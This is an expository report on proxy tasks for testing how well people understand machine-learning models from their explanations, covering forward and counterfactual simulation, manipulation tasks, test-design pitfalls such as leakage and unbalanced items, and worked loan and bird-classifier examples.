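# Proxy tasks for measuring how well people understand a model from its explanations, in tabular, image, text and audio data

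## What it means to test a person's understanding of a model

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sound clip, into an output, such as a score or a label. The calculation is usually too long for anyone to follow. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such models understandable, mostly by giving people explanations, which are information about why a model produced an output or how it works in general. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers can ask people how well they understand the model. They can also give people a proxy task, which is a simplified task with a checkable answer, and use the scores as an indirect measure of understanding.

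Suppose a bank customer, Alex, asks for a higher credit-card limit. A model scores the application 31, and a chart shows how much each of Alex's details raised or lowered the score. Someone studies the chart and says the decision makes sense. A researcher then shows that person a second application and asks them to predict the model's score.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, presented nearly this situation to nine people with no training in machine learning. The model was a small neural network with six input features. All nine could read off the chart which features had mattered most for Alex. But by the time they came to the second applicant, they had also seen curves showing how Alex's score would move if one feature changed, and all nine assumed that those trends held for other people too. The curves described only Alex, so they didn't support that assumption.

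### Rated and demonstrated understanding

*Explainability in Focus*, a research seminar's report edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), defines subjective understanding as the extent to which users believe they understand the model, and objective understanding as the accuracy of that understanding. What the person says about the chart is evidence of subjective understanding, for which a rating item might read "I understand the admission algorithm". What they can do with the second application is evidence of objective understanding.

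Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. By their classification, 25 of these measured objective understanding and 22 measured subjective understanding, but only nine measured both. According to the survey, researchers need proxy tasks because objective understanding has to be tested, whereas a questionnaire is enough to record what people believe they understand.

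Ratings remain popular because they are easy to collect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their understanding of charts about a model's behaviour on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.61 without a written explanation to 3.96 with one. Participants felt they understood the charts better, but the ratings don't show whether any of them could have predicted what the model would do next. Ratings and test scores often differ, so Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both. People who overrate their understanding of a system may rely on it too much, and people who underrate their understanding may neglect the system.

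### Understanding the explanation

A person can understand an explanation correctly and still be wrong about the model. Xuan and colleagues showed how this happens by asking four questions about a person named Alex: which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations they used was enough to answer all four.

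The first two questions can be answered from the chart of feature scores, and everyone got those right. Four of the nine people also used the chart for the third, reasoning that a feature with a negative score must be too low and should be raised. But a high count of missed payments would also lower a score, and a higher count would presumably lower it further. People misread the other explanations too. When shown the smallest set of changes that would raise Alex's score, seven people took the features in that set to be the most important. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", meaning that reading them correctly depends on details of how they were made that they don't show. Showing people all the explanations together did not reliably help, because they tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything.

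This complicates the scoring of any proxy task, since a wrong answer about the second applicant may mean either that the person misread the chart or that the chart never contained the answer. Rong and colleagues therefore treat understanding of the explanation as a separate category, call it an important sanity check, and list eight papers that tested it. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Timo Speith distinguished between understanding the explanation, the output and the model. Knowing why Alex got 31 is a matter of understanding the output, while predicting the next applicant's score requires some understanding of the model.

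### The kinds of explanation

The studies use fairly few types of explanation. Some are local, covering one output, and others are global, covering the whole model. Most of the made-up examples here involve a loan model.

| Type | What the person gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each part of the input | "Debt ratio −12, length of credit history +5" |
| Saliency map | The same for an image, drawn as a heat map | Bright colour over a bird's beak |
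| Rule | A condition under which the output nearly always holds | "More than two late payments: refuse" |
| Example | Cases the model treats as similar | Three earlier applicants with similar records |
| Prototype | A typical case that stands for a class | "Closest to this typical refusal" |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the output | "With two fewer late payments, approve" |
| Concept | A property people have a word for | "Stripes counted towards 'zebra'" |
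| Free text | A reason in sentences | "Refused because the debts are high" |

Feature attributions are the most frequent type in the survey by Rong and colleagues, and two methods of producing them recur throughout the literature. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records what the model outputs for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those results. The weights become the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It divides up the gap between one prediction and the average prediction:

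prediction = average prediction + sum of the feature scores

If the average applicant scored 50, Alex's six feature scores would have to add up to −19, because Alex would be 19 points below average. The total would change for an applicant with a different score.

A common type of saliency map for images marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the model's output. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that changing one pixel of the input may produce a very different map.

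Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared several of the other types on text and tables, and their versions show what participants in such a study actually look at. Their rules came from a method called Anchors, which searches for conditions that, when they apply, make the same prediction highly probable. Their counterfactuals came from sampling around an input until some variants crossed into the other class, then keeping the variant with the fewest edits. For prototypes they built a model that is itself a comparison with stored cases. A neural network g converts an input x into a list of numbers, and the score for a class is

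score = max over that class's prototypes p of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

so that the closest prototype decides the class. The participant sees that prototype, the class score and the features that mattered most for the match.

Free-text explanations need more caution. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. Such text can be plausible without describing how the first model made its decisions. The same concern applies to some degree to every type of explanation in the table that approximates a model from outside. Explanation correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model.

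### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later work uses these levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do their real job with it, as when doctors diagnose patients with a model's help. This provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it and the researcher can control its difficulty. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a number, such as the depth of a decision tree or the correctness of an explanation, and treats it as a sign of quality.

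Proxy tasks, as the term is used here, belong to the human-grounded level of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term differently, for the level that involves no people and uses a formula in place of human judgement. Rong and colleagues later used it for tasks that test users' understanding, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, place such tasks at the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed one such task, predicting the model's output, as a human-grounded experiment. They also listed choosing the better of two explanations, but this measures a preference and doesn't test knowledge of the model.

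A simplified task is worth running if we can learn something about the real task from it, but Doshi-Velez and Kim left open what it must preserve for us to do so. Baer and colleagues offer a modest defence of such tasks, arguing that if an explanation cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. The argument is reasonable, but success on the simplified task is much weaker evidence that an explanation will improve those decisions.

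### Understanding as a set of abilities

Even tests that are clearly about the model can measure different abilities. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding in terms of abilities, which they group into six clusters. Their running example is a model that ranks job applicants.

- Recognising: the hiring manager can tell that the output puts April tenth.
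- Assessing: April can judge whether her rejection was inappropriate, for instance because it rested on a protected attribute.
- Predicting: a careers consultant can foresee that the model will rank her well.
- Intervening, or controlling: April can change her application so that it ranks higher, or a developer can change the model.
- Explaining: someone can state which parts of the application drove the ranking and, for a full account, how the model's components combined them.
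- Designing: a developer can specify a system that would meet the requirements.

Predicting, controlling and explaining a model are separate abilities that draw on different knowledge and skills. Predicting means working out the output from an input, which a person can learn just by watching enough cases. Controlling means starting from a desired output and finding a change that would produce it, so it usually requires knowing which variables matter. Explaining requires putting what one knows into words, while control may require technical know-how instead. Speith and colleagues draw the clusters of abilities as a pyramid with designing at the top, but they do not claim that each ability includes those below it. Someone may be able to explain how a model reached an output but lack the expertise to judge whether the output was appropriate.

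Baer and colleagues found that some people could predict a model's answers without correctly describing the pattern it used. Their participants saw curves in which a heat map highlighted the stretch that a simulated AI had used. A peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves. Of the 51 people whose heat maps were fully correct, 23 got at least 16 right. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, while nine described something else and two named no pattern. Most people who named the rule also predicted at that level (12 of 14). The numbers are small and, as Baer and colleagues point out, a shape in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Still, a researcher who looked only at prediction scores would have credited all 23 with the same understanding.

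One objection to tying understanding to abilities is that a person might understand a system but lack the language or physical means to show it. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but they want an account that researchers can use. Another objection is that someone might repeat an explanation by rote or guess the output by luck. They reply that neither counts as explaining or predicting, and that better tests are needed, such as having people rephrase the explanation or predict a range of altered cases. They rule out self-reports, which cannot separate a sense of understanding from the ability. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may recognise an answer that they could not have produced.

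*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns this account into a definition, under which a person understands something if and only if they have one or several of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, this means the hiring manager understands the model because they can read a rank off a screen. It seems better to name the ability each time, for example by saying that an explanation helped people predict the model or helped them control it.

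### Lipton's objection

The size of models creates another problem for prediction. Lipton called a model simulatable, or transparent in the strictest sense, if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, the person should be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to meet this standard.

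Few sizeable models would pass this test. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, since a large enough one is as hard for a person to follow as a neural network. He also noted that "simple" can refer to the size of the whole model or to the number of steps in a single prediction. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million endpoints, too many to hold in mind, yet each prediction takes only 20 steps.

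Rong and colleagues apply Lipton's point about models to tests of people. They argue that predicting the output is a reasonable measure of understanding only if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. Otherwise, researchers need an easier task, such as asking people which features the model uses. If researchers used the prediction task for a huge image classifier, an explanation that taught people something true about it could look worthless, because no amount of that kind of information would let them work out the output.

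I think this is right about exact simulation and too strict about prediction in general.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, which does not require following the calculation. Someone who notices that a loan model nearly always refuses applicants with several late payments can predict many of its decisions from that alone. People can also fail to predict a model that follows a simple rule. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the rule depended only on one peak or one valley, with its location marked, but 28 of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps still got fewer than 16 of 20 right. A low score on a complex model may therefore come from the model's size, from the explanation, or from people's difficulty in reading the explanation.

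## Choosing a task: what each one tests and where it has been used

Someone who cannot predict a loan model's decisions may still know that it gives missed payments the most weight, or know which of two applicants it will score higher. Researchers test each of these kinds of knowledge with a separate task. The table below defines nine such tasks. Its fifth column matches them to the clusters of abilities that Speith and colleagues proposed, but the match is approximate because most tasks draw on more than one ability.

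| Task | What the participant sees | What they answer | What counts as correct | Ability tested | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new input, often with its explanation | The model's output | The actual output | Predicting | Whether they know the reason or could change the output |
| Relative simulation | Several inputs | Which one the model scores highest | The input with the highest score | Predicting, by comparison | Whether they know any score, or where approval begins |
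| Counterfactual simulation | An input, its output and its explanation, then a changed version of the input | The output for the changed version | The actual output for that version | Predicting the effect of a change | Whether they can predict unrelated inputs |
| Manipulation task | An input and a required direction or target for the output | An edited input | The model's output moves as required | Intervening | Whether they reasoned or used trial and error |
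| Feature-importance question | Explanations and a list of features | Which features the model uses, or their order | The features or order in the model itself | Explaining, in part | Whether each feature raises or lowers the output |
| Marginal-effect question | An input and one named feature | Whether the output rises, falls or stays put if the feature changes | The direction of the actual change | Predicting the effect of a change | The size of the effect, and whether it holds for other inputs |
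| Failure prediction | A new input | Whether the model will be wrong, or what wrong output it will give | The model's actual behaviour on that input | Assessing and predicting | Why the model fails there |
| Class-wise accuracy estimate | Many inputs and outputs | How often the model is right on each class | The true rates | Assessing | Which individual cases will go wrong |
| Mental-model faithfulness | Outputs and explanations | An account of how the model behaves | A close match with the model | Explaining | Whether they can apply the account to a new case |

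### Where the definitions blur

*CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason with explanations, gives forward simulation a compact formula. For an input x, the model f produces an output f(x), and an explanation method computes an explanation e from the input, the output and the model. The participant then forms an estimate from what is on the screen:

estimate = h(x, e)

Here h is whatever reasoning the participant uses. The closer their estimate is to f(x), the better they understand the model. If the outputs are labels, the score is the share of answers that match the model's.

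*Rules or Weights?* (2026) allows the estimate to match either the model's output or the output of the simpler model behind the explanation. These outputs differ when the explanation is inaccurate, and only a match with the model's output counts as objective understanding. Feature-importance questions raise the same problem if the explanation's own ranking is used as the answer key.

The name "counterfactual simulation" is used for two different tasks. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and in Hase and Bansal's work, the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. *Rules or Weights?* and Rong and colleagues use the name for a task in which the participant changes the input to get a different output. Predicting the output of a given change is usually easier than finding a change that produces a given output, so scores on the two tasks aren't comparable.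 This report uses "counterfactual simulation" only for the prediction task and calls the other a manipulation task.

Failure prediction is similarly ambiguous. Rong and colleagues define it as how accurately people predict the model's output in cases where the model is wrong. In other studies, people predict whether the model will be wrong. For example, someone who has noticed that a bird classifier does badly on blurred photographs can often predict when it will fail without knowing which bird it will name instead.

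### What researchers had used by 2022

Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from nine conference series in machine learning and human-computer interaction. In an appendix, they sort the tests of objective understanding by task and data type. The table below shows the number of papers in each cell, with papers that used several tasks counted more than once.

| Task | Tabular | Image or video | Text | Audio |
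|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal-effect question | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Manipulation task | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Feature-importance question | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Relative simulation | 2 | – | – | – |
| Failure prediction | – | 1 | – | – |
| Class-wise accuracy estimate | – | 1 | – | – |
| Mental-model faithfulness | 1 | – | – | – |

Half of the 42 entries use forward simulation, and more than half involve tabular data. Finance is the most common subject. Counterfactual simulation was also used, but it has no row of its own. The survey lists Hase and Bansal's paper, which used it on tabular and text data, under marginal effects.

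The entries come from only 25 papers. Ten of these papers used more than one kind of task, so readers can often compare tasks within a study. Comparing kinds of data is much harder because only two papers, Hase and Bansal's and the one that introduced the Anchors method, have entries for more than one kind. Almost any other comparison between, say, images and tables also involves different models, explanations and participants.

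The empty cells have several possible causes, one of which is that some tasks don't fit some data. A marginal-effect question needs a feature with a name and a value that can go up or down, such as income. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and asking what would happen if one of them rose would be pointless. A researcher would first have to define a feature such as beak length and then make pictures in which nothing else changed. Manipulation tasks on images have the same problem. The one entry, by Ross and colleagues, concerns generative models, which produce images from a set of values that people can adjust.

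Other cells are probably empty because nobody in the surveyed papers had tried the task with that kind of data. Relative simulation would work with photographs, since a researcher could show three and ask which one the model will score highest for "owl". Estimating accuracy for each class requires a classifier, and classifiers exist for every kind of data in the table.

A few gaps come from the way the survey sorts papers. Failure prediction has a single entry, but Shen and Huang's paper, in which people guessed the incorrect labels a model had predicted, appears under forward simulation. The tabular cell for failure prediction is empty because the survey puts Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' test of whether people could spot a model's errors on tabular data under usability. The text and audio columns may also have fewer papers because none of the nine conference series searched specialises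 in language or speech.

Explainability research on audio is scarce in general, not only in user studies. *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability research that used a language model to classify papers, found that 46% demonstrated applications in computer vision and 26% in language, but fewer than 1% in speech or audio. Only 11% of all the papers included a user study. If audio papers included user studies at that rate, audio papers with user studies would make up at most about one in a thousand of all the papers. The survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common, so the share across both fields may be higher.

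### Reviews and studies since 2022

A later review, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), covers 65 user studies published between 2016 and 2023 but sorts them by application domain, such as healthcare or entertainment. It defines understandability as how easy people think the system is to understand. Researchers measured this almost entirely with questionnaires, 5 out of 18 of which were validated, and in one case with an interview.

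The search terms make it hard to tell whether this means proxy tasks had become less common. To be included, a paper had to match "cognitive load", "trust" or "engagement", along with a phrase such as "user experience". Such a search tends to find studies that use ratings, and it might have missed a paper that tested only whether people could predict a model's output.

Individual studies have used the tasks in new ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends counterfactual simulation from models that choose a label to language models that write text. This makes scoring harder, because two differently worded answers may amount to the same output. The curves that Baer and colleagues showed people were time series, which have no column in the survey's table. They chose time series partly because people have strong intuitions about pictures and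 can sometimes succeed on image tasks despite a poor explanation. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews how researchers measure understanding in another field that the table doesn't cover.

### Starting from the use

A table of past practice can tell a researcher what is feasible, but it is a poor guide to what is suitable. Rong and colleagues advise keeping the proxy task close to the final application, and warn that even slight differences may make the findings invalid there. (Results from proxy tasks have in fact failed to carry over to real decisions.) They list four features of a good task:

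- It has a close connection to the real world.
- Participants know something about the subject, but not so much that it affects their performance.
- It is not too complicated to implement, or someone has already implemented it for another purpose.
- It has connections to existing work.

The last two save effort and make results easier to compare. They also favour the task that is already popular, in practice forward simulation, whether or not it suits the use.

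Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, studied how much an explanation's intended use should affect how it is judged. They listed 12 criteria for a good explanation and six contexts in which people might want one, including improving a model, making a decision with its help and auditing it. They asked 35 experts to rate the importance of each criterion in each context from 1 to 5. They then repeated the survey, without the model improvement context, with 32 crowd workers who had investing experience.

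Experts rated faithfulness to the model highest overall, with a combined mean of 4.31, but the order changed with the context of use. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. For decision support, the highest rating (4.31) went to communicating how certain the model is. Ratings did not vary significantly with the application (loans, hiring or medical diagnosis), but I wouldn't rely much on that result because there were only about seven experts per application.

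These opinions about explanations help identify what a task should capture, though they don't directly determine which task to use. For example, if an explanation is meant to help people decide when to rely on a model, the test should involve the model's uncertainty. Liao and colleagues argue that forward simulation misses this, and suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. A feature-importance question that includes minor features seems a better fit for an auditor, who wants to know everything the model uses.

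*CoAX*, by contrast, treats understanding the model's predictions as a prerequisite for working well with it. If so, forward simulation tests something that decision support, auditing and model improvement all depend on. That is a reasonable argument for using it when an explanation has many possible uses, but the general claim seems too strong. Someone who knows that the bird classifier is unreliable on blurred photographs can use it sensibly by checking those by hand, even if they could never predict its labels.

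### Five steps

Mangold and colleagues recommend a six-step procedure for evaluation studies. Researchers first identify the users, then choose goals, build the system to meet those goals, and write research questions, and only in the fifth step do they select metrics. The steps below apply the same order to proxy tasks.

1. State what users should be able to do. "Understand the model" is too vague to test. "Find a change that would get a refused application approved" is specific enough.
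2. Pick the task nearest to that ability. If two tasks fit, prefer the one in which participants do what users will do in practice.
3. Check that people can do it at all. Rong and colleagues say that researchers should gauge a task's difficulty and keep monitoring it, and they recommend a small study beforehand. If nearly everyone fails with any explanation, or nearly everyone succeeds without one, the task cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. The people in the trial should have the same background as the intended users. Computer science students, for instance, are a poor stand-in for bank customers.
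4. Estimate the chance score. This includes what people could score by following a simple habit, such as always giving the most common answer.
5. Decide whether a second task is needed. The last column of the first table helps here. If something it lists would matter to the users, one task is not enough.

### A loan model

Suppose the bank requires a score of 50 and refuses Alex, whose application scored 31 on a model with six features. The bank wants its explanations to help refused applicants improve their applications. This means intervening, so the closest task is a manipulation task. Participants see a refused application with its explanation and edit it, and the researcher runs the edited version through the model to see whether it reaches 50.

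The edits need limits. If participants could change everything by any amount, they could clear all the debts, triple the income and succeed without learning anything about this particular model. Suppose instead that they may move one of six features by one fixed step, up or down, which allows 12 possible edits. If three of them would bring the score to 50, a person choosing at random has a 25% chance of succeeding, and about a 0.4% chance of succeeding on four such applications in a row. The researcher can calculate these chances in advance by running all 12 edits through the model.

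If hardly anyone succeeds in the trial run, a marginal-effect question would be an easier alternative, such as "If Alex had fewer missed payments, would the score go up or down?" This is further from what applicants have to do, because participants are given the feature and don't have to judge whether the change would be large enough. If the manipulation task does work, the question is still useful as a second task, because it can help show whether people who found a successful edit knew which way the feature pushed the score. Xuan and colleagues' participants often got this wrong when they had only a chart of feature scores.

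A loan officer who has to warn customers about likely refusals needs to predict the model's decisions, so forward simulation would suit that job. If the model refuses 70% of applicants and the test has the same mix, someone who always answers "refuse" will score 70%, but they would score only 50% on a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

Combining several tasks in this way is already common with tabular data. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) gave participants six questions about patient records for each of two interfaces. The questions included looking up a patient's prediction, naming the feature that contributed most, and judging the effect of a hypothetical change to one feature. Participants could write "I cannot tell", which was meant to keep guesses out of the scores. Looking up a prediction shows that someone can use the interface, not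 that they understand the model, and in Speith and colleagues' terms it is closer to recognising than to predicting.

### An image classifier

Suppose a conservation group uses a model to sort bird photographs into ten species. Staff suspect that the model relies partly on the background and so might mislabel a gull photographed in a field. They want explanations that would let a reviewer notice this.

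Forward simulation is the most common task for images, but participants who can identify the bird's species can do well without using the explanation. If the model is right 90% of the time, they can score 90% by naming the species they see, so comparing their score with chance, one in ten, would be badly misleading. When the model is wrong, participants may be unable to predict its exact label. For models this hard to predict, Rong and colleagues suggest an easier task, such as a feature-importance question.

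Asking which features the model uses is also closer to what the reviewer has to do. Participants look at a set of saliency maps and say whether the model uses each of eight features, such as the beak, the water or the sky. The researcher needs an answer key that doesn't come from the maps. One way to get it is to alter each feature in many photographs, for instance by moving the birds onto new backgrounds, and record whether the model's output changes. If the model uses four of the eight features, a participant who answers "yes" to everything gets four right, and one who guesses at random also averages four. A participant who guesses has about a 3.5% chance of getting seven or more right.

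A trial run should include some people who see no maps. If they say that the model uses the background, perhaps because they have heard that image classifiers often do, researchers should change the question. They could instead ask which of several backgrounds affects the output.

The wording should also keep attention on the model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies on saliency maps, found that the maps helped less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. Asking "Which bird is this?" would test whether the maps help people identify birds, and a poor result would be little evidence of whether people can find out what the classifier relies on.

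Whether the group needs a second task depends on what happens after the review. If staff will choose individual photographs to check by hand, failure prediction is the task closest to that decision. If they plan to let the model label some species without human checks, they need to know how often it is right on each of those species, and a class-wise accuracy estimate would test that directly.

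## Building a prediction test that measures understanding

People can do well on forward simulation, the most common proxy task, without understanding the model. The explanation may reveal the output. Participants may give the true answer each time and score well because the model is usually right. If they can skip items, they may answer only the easy ones. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to rule out all three problems, and they also measured people's accuracy before showing them any explanations.

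### Keeping explained items apart from test items

If participants can see a new applicant's SHAP chart while predicting the loan model's score, they can get the exact output by adding the six feature scores to the average prediction. This requires arithmetic but no knowledge of the model. LIME has the same problem because its usual display includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction.

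To fix this, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another, without showing explanations during the test. Participants benefit only if they learn something general from the explained cases and apply it to new ones.

Not every study does this. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test in which participants saw an explanation of the item whose output they had to predict. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, which may have been enough to identify the output.

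Explanations don't always have to be kept separate from test items. Baer and colleagues showed a heat map with every test item, but it marked only the part of the input the simulated AI had used, so participants still had to know what a peak or valley there meant.

Free-text explanations are harder to handle because a good reason often implies the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated how often this happens by giving a language model the explanation alone and checking whether it could name the output. With explanations written by people, it could do so about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97% for a set of sentence pairs. They don't regard such explanations as bad, and they propose a score that adjusts for the leak. For each item, the gain is 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if right only without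 it, and 0 otherwise. Then

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those and stays at 60% on the other ten. The plain average gain is 36 points, but the adjusted score is only 20 points because the ten explanations that don't leak count for half of it. This equal weighting is also a weakness of the method, because if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score.

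### Balancing correct and incorrect outputs

As with the bird photographs, someone who knows the true labels can predict an accurate model's outputs without understanding the model. If the model is right 85% of the time, this person scores 85% by always giving the true label. On a test where the model is right on half the items, the same strategy scores 50%. The table shows how this changes the comparison between participants when there are two possible labels.

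| Participant | Ordinary items | Balanced items |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the true label | 85% | 50% |
| Gives the true label, but also foresees a third of the model's errors | 90% | 67% |
| Predicts the model perfectly | 100% | 100% |

Knowing a third of the model's errors raises a participant's score by five points on ordinary items and by 17 on balanced ones, so balancing also makes real knowledge easier to detect.

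Hase and Bansal's models were right 81% to 83% of the time, so participants could have predicted most of the outputs just by giving the correct label. Balancing the items prevented this. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the model had labelled half of each correctly. Giving the correct label every time then scores 50%, as does always answering "positive". A screening test checked that participants understood the balancing.

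In a balanced test, the model is wrong on half the items, which is much more often than in practice. The score therefore doesn't estimate how well people would predict the model in use. Researchers can get a rough estimate by scoring the two halves separately and weighting them by how often the model is right or wrong, in this example as 0.85 × accuracy where the model is right + 0.15 × accuracy where it is wrong.

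Balancing also fails if participants make the same mistakes as the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants. On several sets of balanced items, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. Getting from 50% to 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The experiment covered only fairly small language models and familiar datasets, but people could presumably share a classifier's errors too, for instance when a sarcastic review fools both.

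One possible fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that prior knowledge of the task doesn't help. Poché and colleagues found that this brings back the leak. A dummy explanation that only named the class behind each label beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including such a dummy in any test of this kind, over-sampling the model's errors, and using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. Baer and colleagues went further and invented the curves and the rule, so participants could not answer from what they already knew.

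### Requiring an answer to every item

Some explanations apply to only a few inputs. A rule such as "refuse applicants with more than two late payments" does not help predict the decision for an applicant who has always paid on time. In an earlier comparison of LIME with Anchors, participants could decline to answer. Hase and Bansal argue that scoring only the answered items favours overly specific explanations.

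Suppose a rule covers eight of 20 items. Participants who see it answer those eight correctly and skip the rest, for an accuracy of 100%. With another explanation, participants answer all 20 and get 15 right, for an accuracy of 75%. The rule looks better even though it led to fewer correct predictions. If participants must answer every item, the first group guesses on the other 12, gets about six right and scores about 70%.

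Forced answers hide whether a person knows when a rule doesn't apply, which is part of understanding a model. Researchers can recover this information by asking for a confidence rating with each prediction.

### Measuring accuracy before and after explanations

People who see 16 inputs with the model's outputs may work out a good deal without any explanation. Hase and Bansal's forward test separates this from the effect of the explanations:

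1. Participants study 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2.

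Their counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, its true label, the model's output and a changed version of the input, and they predict the output for the changed version. In the second, they do this again while also seeing an explanation of the original output, which they already know. Each changed version has a 50% chance of keeping the original output, so participants who always predict that output are right about half the time.

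An algorithm altered one to three features in a table or swapped up to five words in a review. For example, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The second sentence is unnatural, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, but they wanted to cover all of the model's behaviour, including on strange inputs. The model called both versions positive. LIME had given positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which appear in both versions. Five of the six people who saw LIME's or the prototype model's explanation predicted the output correctly, up from three before they saw it.

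In another item, the only condition in an Anchors rule was the word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no information about the new output.

Hase and Bansal seem to go slightly too far in attributing any improvement between rounds to the explanations on the grounds that nothing else was added. Participants in both tests also got a second attempt at the same items, and those in the forward test got a second look at the examples. A control group that goes through both rounds without explanations would show how much people improve with practice alone. Groups that do badly in the first round by chance will also tend to improve in the second. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started above or very close to the average.

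The choice of changes also matters, because questions whose answers people already predict well leave little room for an explanation to help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, before and after seeing explanations. They were instructed to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Before seeing explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the alteration swapped a word like "all" for "some", but only 36% when it overturned an assumption in the original question. With explanations, overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

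### What Hase and Bansal found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different data and a different explanation. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained. The text data were film reviews. The tabular data were records of individuals, and the model predicted whether each person earned over $50,000 a year.

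The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data, so each response counts once in each pair of columns.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
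| Anchors rule | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Counterfactual | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| All four combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

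Only two results are statistically significant: LIME helped with tabular data, and prototypes helped people predict the effect of a change. Combining the explanations produced no clear benefit.

Hase and Bansal warn that the intervals are wide and that readers should treat the results with caution, since other methods may help too. The 2,166 responses come from only about four tests for each pairing of an explanation with a dataset. We can't conclude that LIME works on tables and not on text, because the gap between those two results is about 10 points and a rough calculation gives it a margin of 13 either way. With 20 estimates in the table, we would also expect about one to reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

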